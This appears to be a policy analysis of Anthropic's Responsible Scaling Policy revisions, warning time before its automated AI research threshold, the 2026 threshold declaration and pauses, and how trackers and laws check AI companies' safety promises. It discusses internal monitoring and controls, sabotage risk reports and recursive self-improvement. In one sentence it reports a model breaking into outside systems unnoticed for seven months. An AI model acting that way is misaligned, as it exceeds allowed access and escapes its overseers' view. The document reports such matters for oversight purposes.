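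Both inputs are rough. Nevo had a government programme in mind, and a company aiming for SL4 instead of SL5 might finish sooner. Anthropic wrote only that powerful AI "may" arrive in that period. If Anthropic published build times for the slowest parts of its security work, graders could estimate L much better.

### How the warning shrinks

A company that expects a capability in 24 months has less time than that to prepare if it wants to be confident its safeguards will be ready. Suppose the forecast follows a bell curve centred on 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months. A safeguard that takes 24 months to build then has only an even chance of being ready in time. For a 95% chance, the company needs one it can build in about 14 months.

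It also loses time between tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that a test should give a warning while a model still needed about six times more scaling to become dangerous. At the ninefold yearly growth in the current policy's example, a sixfold increase takes just under 10 months. If a company tests every six months and a model passes the warning level the day after a test, fewer than four months of warning remain when the next test catches it.

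In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. It thought the risk was minimal at the time. In the same update it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Better tests are worth some delay, but a longer interval can leave less time to prepare safeguards after a test gives warning.

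Faster progress shortens the warning time again. If progress doubles in speed, the sixfold buffer lasts less than five months, so a company testing every six months could discover the capability after it had arrived. AI might also speed up work on safeguards, but it would probably help more with classifiers and monitoring software than with data centres, special hardware or supplier vetting. The safeguards that take longest to build are therefore likely to fall furthest behind.

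### ASL-4 on paper

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 models. This was sensible because the company would have had to work out what ASL-4 required while its models were still at a lower level.

Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1 of the policy, on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before ASL-3 came into force. It promised instead to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. In its public summary, Anthropic described the version as a minor update and didn't mention dropping the promise.

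Some press coverage in 2025 criticised Anthropic for abandoning the promise just as it was about to fall due. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat groups, so defining a whole level in advance would add needless complexity. This argument has some merit, because a model may become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre at designing weapons, and it would be odd to require the same safeguards for both. But Anthropic could have abandoned the levels and still written down the safeguards for each threshold well in advance. Its new promise was about when to review the thresholds, so engineers could not use it to work out which safeguards to build.

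Version 2.1 did say more about when the company would need stronger protection. It split the threshold for automated AI research in two:

- The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It required an affirmative case about misalignment.
- The upper threshold was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. By then, Anthropic was to have at least the ASL-4 security standard, which was meant to stop state-level thieves.

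It also added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These models, too, would need safeguards beyond ASL-3.

These were real triggers for a level that nobody had specified in detail. That spring's policy also required a follow-up test whenever Anthropic upgraded a model to ASL-3, to confirm that the model didn't need stronger safeguards. Because ASL-4 was undefined, the company was ready to act only if the test showed that ASL-3 was enough. If the model needed more, staff would have had to design the safeguards before building them.

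By late 2025, Anthropic was finding it harder to defend its conclusion that its models had not reached the lower threshold. It had already expressed the doubts it would raise about Opus 4.6 in February 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, where it wrote that ruling out the threshold took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It did not rely on those assessments alone, since at the launch of Opus 4.5 it had promised sabotage risk reports for all frontier models clearly more capable than that one.

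Anthropic then replaced the whole scheme with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which confines the ASLs to an appendix of notes. For each threshold, the new policy sets out an argument that developers should be able to make, for example that thieves could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, instead of a level of safeguards. This avoids prescribing a measure that may turn out to be useless, but nobody can estimate how long the safeguards will take to build until someone decides which ones will support the argument.

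One of Anthropic's board members described the change as no longer tying the company to the mast, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. When Anthropic had to pause until its safeguards were ready, it would have lost months of business if it forecast the timing badly. Without that requirement, the same mistake can leave a model without the protection it needs.

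### The threshold for automated research

With version 3.0, Anthropic removed the lower threshold and reworded the upper one. It then clarified the wording twice within five months.

| Version | Date | Threshold for faster AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | AI causes a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling" |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
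| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | As before, but "progress" means overall AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace seen without such help; automation plausibly explains much of the increase; further acceleration is likely |

The policy's other route to this threshold is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff.

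The policy's example, in which doubled progress means 81-fold growth in a year instead of ninefold, shows how much the April clarification matters. If AI makes researchers twice as productive and algorithms therefore improve twice as fast, they improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold. If computing power still only triples, combined growth is 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. For growth to reach 81-fold with the same computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times their normal speed.

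A company could therefore double its researchers' output and still be well short of the threshold. Anthropic says it had always meant overall progress, and that readers had pointed out the ambiguity. Overall progress is probably the better measure of danger, but it takes longer to observe. A manager may notice within weeks that staff are getting twice as much done, whereas the company can see the effect on new models only after training them.

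The July wording can raise the threshold further. Suppose that growth averaged ninefold a year before AI contributed much, but reached 12-fold a year in the best sustained period. Doubling the average pace would put the threshold at 81-fold growth a year, while doubling the best pace would put it at 144-fold. Using the best period guards against mistaking an ordinary good year for automation, but it also requires a larger AI-driven speed-up.

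### Just under two

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible.

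METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal. In the policy's example, that would mean 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold. No existing measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. METR therefore thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

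This was METR's second complaint about how Anthropic had presented the subject. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted the low rating for the July models, so the dispute was about whether Anthropic had passed a warning level and whether its readers could tell.

On 5 November METR published its own assessment. According to AP (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI.) METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration,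 and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the trend.

In the policy's example, 1.3 times normal speed means about 17-fold growth in a year, and three times normal speed means 729-fold. With a range that wide, a company could honestly deny for a long time that it had crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had waited until even the low end of such a range reached twice normal speed, the central estimate would have been about three times. An uncertain threshold wastes warning time mainly because the company spends months becoming sure it has crossed it, when it needs those months to build safeguards.

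In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had not taken part in the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. METR was more cautious. It wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

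### The declaration in November

Anthropic settled the question in an unusual place. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and US law required it to describe its main risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the same passage:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
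- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold crossed based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also didn't seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on a doubling it expects.

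Acting on an expectation is the right approach if the aim is to be ready in time, because a benchmark result shows how fast research was going when staff built the model, possibly months earlier. But outsiders cannot check the expectation, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the things it had redacted from METR's assessment.

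Anyone who followed only Anthropic's safety pages could have missed the news. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported on the eve of the share sale that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That part was presumably the automated-research threshold. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, but version 3.4 remained current, so the company had not changed the threshold again after meeting it. A tracker should add securities filings to its sources, especially because companies can be sued for misleading investors.

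The 2025 policy would have required security against state-level thieves at the threshold of dramatic acceleration. The current policy, as GovAI explains, commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The next table lists the company's plans for this threshold and how far each had progressed by 10 November.

| Anthropic's own plan | State when it declared the threshold met |
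|---|---|
| Ambitious security research | Two prototypes finished; some of the controls going into use |
| Systematic alignment assessments | Still running; the dated goal retired on 19 October |
| Central records of critical AI development, searched by AI for threats | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Internal red-teaming better than the bug bounties | Reported complete on 6 October |

Anthropic had done much of this work. The central records are perhaps the most relevant item, since they are meant to show what both people and AI systems are doing inside the company. Their deadline was still seven weeks away. Anthropic had once planned to have protection from states at this point, but it almost certainly did not, since its work on extreme security had only begun to move beyond prototypes.

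Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Under the timing condition, a company should work out those implications before it meets the threshold, because each month spent evaluating them uses up a month of warning.

### What Anthropic paused

On 30 November, 20 days after the declaration, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays. Press reports differ on what the delays covered. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to tighten security around its weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) applies the six weeks to the model's release. *Anthropic is pausing the release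 of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also describes a pause in general release.

The passages that CyberScoop quotes suggest that these were separate measures:

| What Anthropic held back | Reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were below the standard that more capable models require | When the classifiers are good enough |
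| Full use of one frontier model by staff | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Training of the next-generation model, on Nolan's account | Weight security and alignment | After at least six weeks; longer if progress by January is unsatisfactory |

Amodei tied the pause in releases to a standard rather than a number of weeks, which fits Nolan's reading better. Either way, the pause applied to new models, so customers kept the ones they already had. A tracker should record the three measures separately, because a pause in releases alone would not affect a dangerous model that staff were already using.

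Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called the company's actions voluntary, so they don't appear to be the delay that Anthropic's policy requires when it has a clear lead. The first condition for that delay is that Anthropic has, or is about to develop, a model that meets the threshold. Anthropic may now satisfy this condition, since it has declared the threshold met. The second condition is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and METR's study of Anthropic could not provide that evidence.

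Six weeks is a reasonable period for some of this work. Anthropic took about two months to narrow Fable 5's biology classifier, and it can strengthen monitoring at a similar pace. But six weeks, or about 1.4 months in the timing condition, is far too short for security work such as Nevo's programme, which takes 24 to 36 months. The transfer of staff may do more in the long run. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

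Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model to help train the next. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Such a wait adds warning time because testers can examine a model before it speeds up work on its successor. Two weeks is enough to run a set of tests, but Anthropic's oldest known incident of a model breaking into outside systems went unnoticed for about seven months.

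Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect a short delay to seriously harm the company, which weakens the argument that slowing down would be too damaging for a careful company. We can infer little from this about how they would react to a two-year delay.

### The condemnation and Amodei's reply

By then Anthropic was under heavy criticism. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, several Nobel laureates, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf joined others in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

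The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) makes the case in more detail. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic the guiltiest of the AI companies on self-improvement and accused it of presenting the practice to investors as a competitive advantage. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, wanted the company to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and to push for a law that would also bind its competitors. The institute's evidence includes the February rewrite, METR's finding of nearly doubled speed, and Anthropic's disclosure that Claude writes over 90% of its own code.

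The history of ASL-4, including the removal of the lower threshold, supports the charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges. Saying that it did so "quietly" is fair for March 2025 but not for February 2026, when the company published its reasons at length. The institute's evidence was also slightly out of date. It quoted Anthropic's warning that it might soon meet the threshold, but the company had said eight days earlier that it had already met it.

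The institute also publishes the AI Safety Index, which had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies in July. A company can rank first in a poor group and still be unsafe, so the two positions don't contradict each other. But the institute chooses the Index's indicators and evidence, so after a public campaign against one of the companies, it should explain how it keeps the campaign from influencing those choices.

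*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the delays, defends the strategy of leading the field in order to improve it. Amodei argues that other companies copy safety practices that help Anthropic recruit staff and win customers, and that a leading company has more of this influence. Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and calls this "a real tension". Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but is now convinced that the field has to slow down.

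Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. He considers two ways for the government to control that pace. It could limit the computing power companies spend on AI research, or block the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. According to CyberScoop, Amodei is more enthusiastic about the second, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

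That is very close to the promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew in 2026, except that it would apply to every company. It is consistent with Anthropic's view that one company can't bear the burden of pausing alone. The law would again require a pause if safeguards weren't ready in time, so a model would be delayed instead of left unprotected. Legislators would still have to define the safeguards early enough for companies to build them, a step that Anthropic never completed for ASL-4.

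### Whether the warning was useful

Anthropic could have treated any of several earlier events as the signal to start building. The last column shows the months from each event to the declaration of 10 November 2026.

| Possible warning | Date | Months of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promises to define ASL-4 | 19 September 2023 | 38 |
| Anthropic ties state-proof security to dramatic acceleration | 31 March 2025 | 19 |
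| Anthropic first reports that the lower threshold is hard to rule out | Late 2025 | About 12 |
| Anthropic repeats this for Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | 9 |
| Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold | 2 November 2026 | Less than 1 |

Only the first would have left enough time for a programme of two to three years. A start in March 2025 might have been early enough for SL4, which was closer to what Anthropic had in mind for ASL-4, but nobody has published a firm build time for SL4. In 2023 Anthropic could not have known which year a model would reach the threshold. Its promise to define the next level early was useful because it did not depend on a forecast.

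The lower threshold also partly worked. Because of it, Anthropic said publicly, about a year ahead, that its models were approaching the automation of research work, and wrote sabotage reports that the policy did not yet require. Anthropic improved its monitoring, red-teaming and ordinary security in that time, but a year is too short to rebuild data centres. Anthropic removed this threshold in February, and its policy has since had no comparable marker before the upper one.

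METR calls the upper threshold an early warning, and on that view the real danger is still to come. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. If the extrapolation is roughly right, the threshold came early enough for better classifiers and for the central records due in January, but one to two years too late for security that can withstand state attackers. If progress slows, there may be time for that security too.

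A grader does not have to choose between these forecasts. Anthropic now has a list of the controls it would need for extreme security, and it could estimate how long each would take to build and publish the range. If a control takes longer to build than Anthropic's own forecast allows, a grader can mark it as late today.

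## Checking later whether promises were kept

Once a promise falls due, a tracker can check what the company did instead of estimating what it will do, but few trackers do this systematically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks have been limited so far, partly because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little and there is no standard audit.

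### Keeping a record of each promise

Checking should start on the day a company makes a promise. The checker saves the exact text, the date and the company's name, because companies take documents down and reword them. Even a small change in wording can decide who is bound. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company that never overtook GPT-4 could argue that the July text didn't apply to its models, but it couldn't argue that under the September text.

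Anthropic makes this checking easier than most companies do. Its policy page lists every version with its date, often with a marked-up comparison to the previous one. In May 2026 the list had no such comparison for version 3.0, the largest rewrite, so readers had to compare the two texts themselves.

Next, the checker writes down what would count as keeping the promise before looking at any evidence. Suppose a company has promised to publish a safety framework and instead publishes a summary of its existing rules on AI. A checker who sets the standard only after seeing the summary may be more lenient with a company that has a good reputation.

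After the due date, the checker looks for public evidence and chooses a verdict.

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The evidence meets the standard set beforehand | Anthropic's red-teaming goal, on the company's own account |
| Broken | The promise fell due and the evidence shows that the company did not do it | Mistral's safety framework, due in February 2025 |
| Changed before it fell due | The company withdrew or weakened the promise while it still had time to keep it | Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 |
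| Cannot be told | The wording is too vague, or the evidence is private | Most companies' 2023 pledges to guard their model weights against insiders |

Scorecards need a separate category for promises that a company changes before breaking them. If these counted as kept, a company could earn a perfect record by withdrawing every promise it was about to break. But marking them as broken would make a company that announced a change and gave its reasons look no better than one that ignored its promise. Most of the pause pledges that several companies have dropped belong in this category.

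A checker also needs a rule for interpreting a company's silence about a promise. If a company promised to publish something and nobody can find it, that is good evidence of a breach. The same is true of a bug bounty, which cannot work unless people know about it. But a company can restrict access to its model weights without telling anyone, so silence about this is much weaker evidence.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

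The most thorough check of this kind so far covers the 2023 White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company got one mark for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise.

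Wang and colleagues used only what companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They searched by hand, with some help from an AI search tool. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements. The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the combinations. If each had given a mark about half the time, they would have agreed on about half by chance, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. They also refined their criteria while scoring, which probably made the final scores more consistent but means they had not fixed every standard in advance.

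The average company earned about 53%, or 16 of the 30 marks (the abstract gives 52%). OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. Apple had been a signatory for only five months, while the others had been signatories for at least fifteen.

| Commitment | Indicators | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by simulated attack (red-teaming) | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed |
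| Sharing information | 4 | Every company had joined a forum for this; only OpenAI and Anthropic got the mark for sharing with government |
| Securing model weights | 3 | Average of 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Average of 34.4%; eight companies got nothing |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | Average of 92.2% |
| Public reporting | 7 | Every company reported its model's capabilities |
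| Research on risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection got the mark for empowering their trust and safety teams |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company got the mark for helping citizens understand AI |

Weight security had the lowest scores, although the paper gives two averages for it, 17% and 23%. With three indicators for each of 16 companies, these equal 8 and 11 marks out of 48. Palantir, a data analysis company, appears to account for the difference, because the text lists it among eleven companies with no marks for weight security but the table of scores gives it all three. The text also says that no company got full marks, which supports the lower average. Either way, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best among the large AI developers, with two marks each. Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described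 secure research environments and access controls.

Weight security accounts for only 3 of the 30 marks, so a company could disclose nothing about it and still score up to 90%. Public reporting accounts for 7 marks.

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, compared with about 40% for the rest. This doesn't show that membership or the commitments made them behave better, because the AI search covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, about half a year before the first companies signed. Some of the marks may be for things they were already doing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories did well because the commitments suited their businesses.

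### What a zero means

The study's main limit is that it counts a lack of public evidence as failure. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish. A company might have kept the others privately and still scored zero. It might also have published evidence that the researchers didn't find.

Wang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the companies made these promises in public, partly to earn public trust, and control what they disclose. They accept that full openness about security could help thieves, but point out that at least one company earned each of the three marks for weight security, so the others could probably say more. This is a good reason to criticise the companies for saying so little, but not to conclude that they left their weights unprotected.

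The rule is also inconsistent when a promise hardly applies to a company. Most of the marks for labelling audio and images went to companies that make neither, because a company with nothing to label gets full marks. But the researchers say that some signatories largely do not develop models, and these could get zero for not describing how they protect model weights. It would be fairer to leave the score blank in both cases.

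With a separate verdict for "cannot be told", the weight security result would be that the companies had documented 8 (or 11) of the 48 measures and that nobody outside could tell about the rest. The true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. That is less striking than an average of 17%, but a government could use it to work out what to ask for.

In the Leverhulme Centre's 2023 exercise, *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave a policy two points for each of 42 practices it met, one if it "maybe" did and none if it did not. The middle mark is more lenient on unclear policies, but adding up the points hides the uncertainty. A company with 42 maybes would get 50%, the same as one that clearly met 21 practices and clearly failed the other 21.

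Checkers can also ask companies what they have done. In December 2024 the Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, wrote to Amazon asking for a statement on its progress towards the White House commitments and a separate accord on elections. Earlier that year, MIT Technology Review had asked the seven original signatories a similar question, and six replied. Asking helps when a company has published nothing, but the answers need checking too. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for this because they read the commitment as a promise to share more than the public already gets.

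### Delivery on the Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check than a promise about weight security, because anyone can look for the published framework.

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the original sixteen signatories when the deadline passed. Ten, including Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project also found that even the better-performing companies' risk thresholds were vague.

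METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps a simpler record of which signatories have published a framework at all. It lists twelve companies with a framework, six with nothing, and two doubtful cases. IBM had published a summary of its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight companies failed to honour the commitment, which is right only if the IBM and Samsung documents don't count. The checker should have decided before the deadline whether such documents would count.

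In July 2026, seventeen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still advising Z.ai (which signed the commitments as Zhipu AI) and Mistral to publish a full framework. It gave the same advice to DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, but neither had signed the commitments, so only Z.ai and Mistral had broken a promise.

In the more important Seoul promise, companies committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept this promise if its thresholds are vague. The promise also has no exception for when rivals are careless. A company that later publishes a framework with such an exception has met the publication deadline, but its promise is arguably weaker than the one it made in Seoul.

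Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 shows how a commitment without a deadline can leave a dispute unresolved. The company launched the model without a safety report. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with Google's White House pledge to publish such reports for all major new models. Google published a report later. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers accused the company that August of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling the commitments and that outside testers had checked the model.

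The delay defeated part of the report's purpose, because people were using the model before they could read about its risks. But the promise to report on a model's capabilities does not say when the report must appear. The lawmakers' letter asked Google to set a specific timeline for future releases, which would let a checker settle similar cases quickly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fairest entry is probably that Google published the report late, but that the wording of the promise leaves unclear whether this broke it.

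### Anthropic's list of its own shortfalls

Some breaches are visible only from inside a company. In October 2024, after the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publicly disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements.

| Shortfall | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit | Extended the limit to six months |
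| It replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, as one reading of the text required | Clarified the text |
| Some tests lacked basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities | Began to track such gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to establish the promised safety buffer | Noted the problem in the new policy |

The three-day delay is the easiest of the four shortfalls to understand and the least important. The missing methods, such as keeping a model's best answer from several tries and asking it to reason step by step, matter more. Meta's low cyberattack scores show how much such gaps can matter. Anthropic thought there was little risk that they had mattered in its own case, and that none of the four shortfalls had made its models meaningfully less safe.

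An outsider could hardly have discovered most of this, so the list is valuable evidence that Anthropic was checking itself. But as is usual with self-reporting, Anthropic chose what to look for and judged how serious it was. In three of the four cases, the company responded at least partly by changing the policy. Each change has a reasonable explanation, but a company that always changed its policy and never its conduct would also end up with a clean record. A tracker should therefore record how the company responded to each breach, as well as the breach itself.

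Staff can report what the company leaves out. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated policy on how employees can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The update added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The public would learn more if Anthropic also published how many reports it receives and how many it upholds.

### Whether grading changes conduct

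Trackers are meant to make companies behave better, and there is some evidence that companies pay attention to them. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing, and some companies now publish their whistleblowing policies. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Google DeepMind's score rose from 1.76 to 2.01 and Meta's from 1.06 to 1.32.

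Other causes could explain most of this. A new California law protecting whistleblowers took effect in January 2026, shortly before Anthropic updated its reporting policy. The institute itself notes that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. A published policy may also change little. The Index's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality, but thought Meta had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

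The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. xAI stopped answering the survey in 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh. Anthropic's score barely moved over three editions, from 2.64 to 2.67 to 2.66. During the same period, all four leading American companies weakened their pledges to pause, although trackers had been giving credit for such pledges.

A flat score is weak evidence that a company hasn't improved, though. The panel and the indicators changed, and reviewers may also expect more of a company as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic could have improved a good deal and still scored 2.66.

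A better test would compare practices that scorecards grade with similar ones that they don't. If companies improved both equally, something other than the grades was probably responsible. Researchers can also interview the people involved, as Kogen did in a 2024 study, cited by Wang and colleagues, of an older index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 campaigning groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy material. AI scorecards may similarly help campaigners and legislators put pressure on companies. The present evidence suggests that grades have changed what companies disclose more than how they protect their models, though even the evidence on disclosure is thin.

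### Laws and the White House accord

Public authorities, unlike scorecards, can penalise a company for breaking a promise. Whether they do so depends on whether the rules require the company to keep the promise or only to publish it.

| Check | When it applies | What it requires | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Write, implement and publish a safety framework | Publication, and content that the company chooses |
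| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Mainly publication and reporting |
| Illinois' SB 315 | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits | Possibly content, depending on what auditors examine |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; first deadline 31 December | Internal safety teams, outside auditors and board oversight | Neither, because it is voluntary |

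California's law goes furthest of those now in force. A large developer must "implement" its framework as well as publish it, according to the bill summary on CalMatters, so a company that ignores its own framework takes a legal risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that the state's attorney general enforces the law. But the law does not make developers promise much. It also covers only catastrophic risk, which the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage.

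The law also lets companies change their promises. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Because companies may write a separate document for regulators, a checker has to find out whether a promise appears in the document the law covers. California cannot rely on independent auditors for this because the final law omits the outside audits required in earlier proposals, as the law firm Steptoe notes.

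New York's act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company covered. Such a fine probably matters less to these companies than the publicity. The duty to report incidents may be more useful to trackers than the duty to publish a framework, because an incident can show whether a safeguard worked.

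Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor with access to a company's records could settle many of the cases that a tracker has to mark "cannot be told", including most of those on weight security. How useful the audits are will depend on how much auditors may see and publish. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that a company can give generous access and still withhold much of the evidence from the public.

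The White House accord could produce audits sooner. President Trump and six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It set no deadlines until the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the date carries no penalty. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Board reviews also have a January date, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor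 model safety’*.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the voluntary accord binding. However, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

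The dates and auditors are a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had neither. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a progress report about six months after making such commitments. For this accord, that would be the end of March 2027.

A tracker can start its entry on the accord now. It should first record exactly who signed, since Open Magazine lists xAI where most reports list SpaceX. Then it should decide what counts as hiring an auditor. A reasonable standard would be a signed contract with a named firm that has no other business with the company; a statement that talks are under way would not be enough. If a company has named nobody by 1 January, the tracker should ask it directly. Unless the company admits that it has no auditor, the entry should read "cannot be told", because a company could hire an auditor without announcing it.
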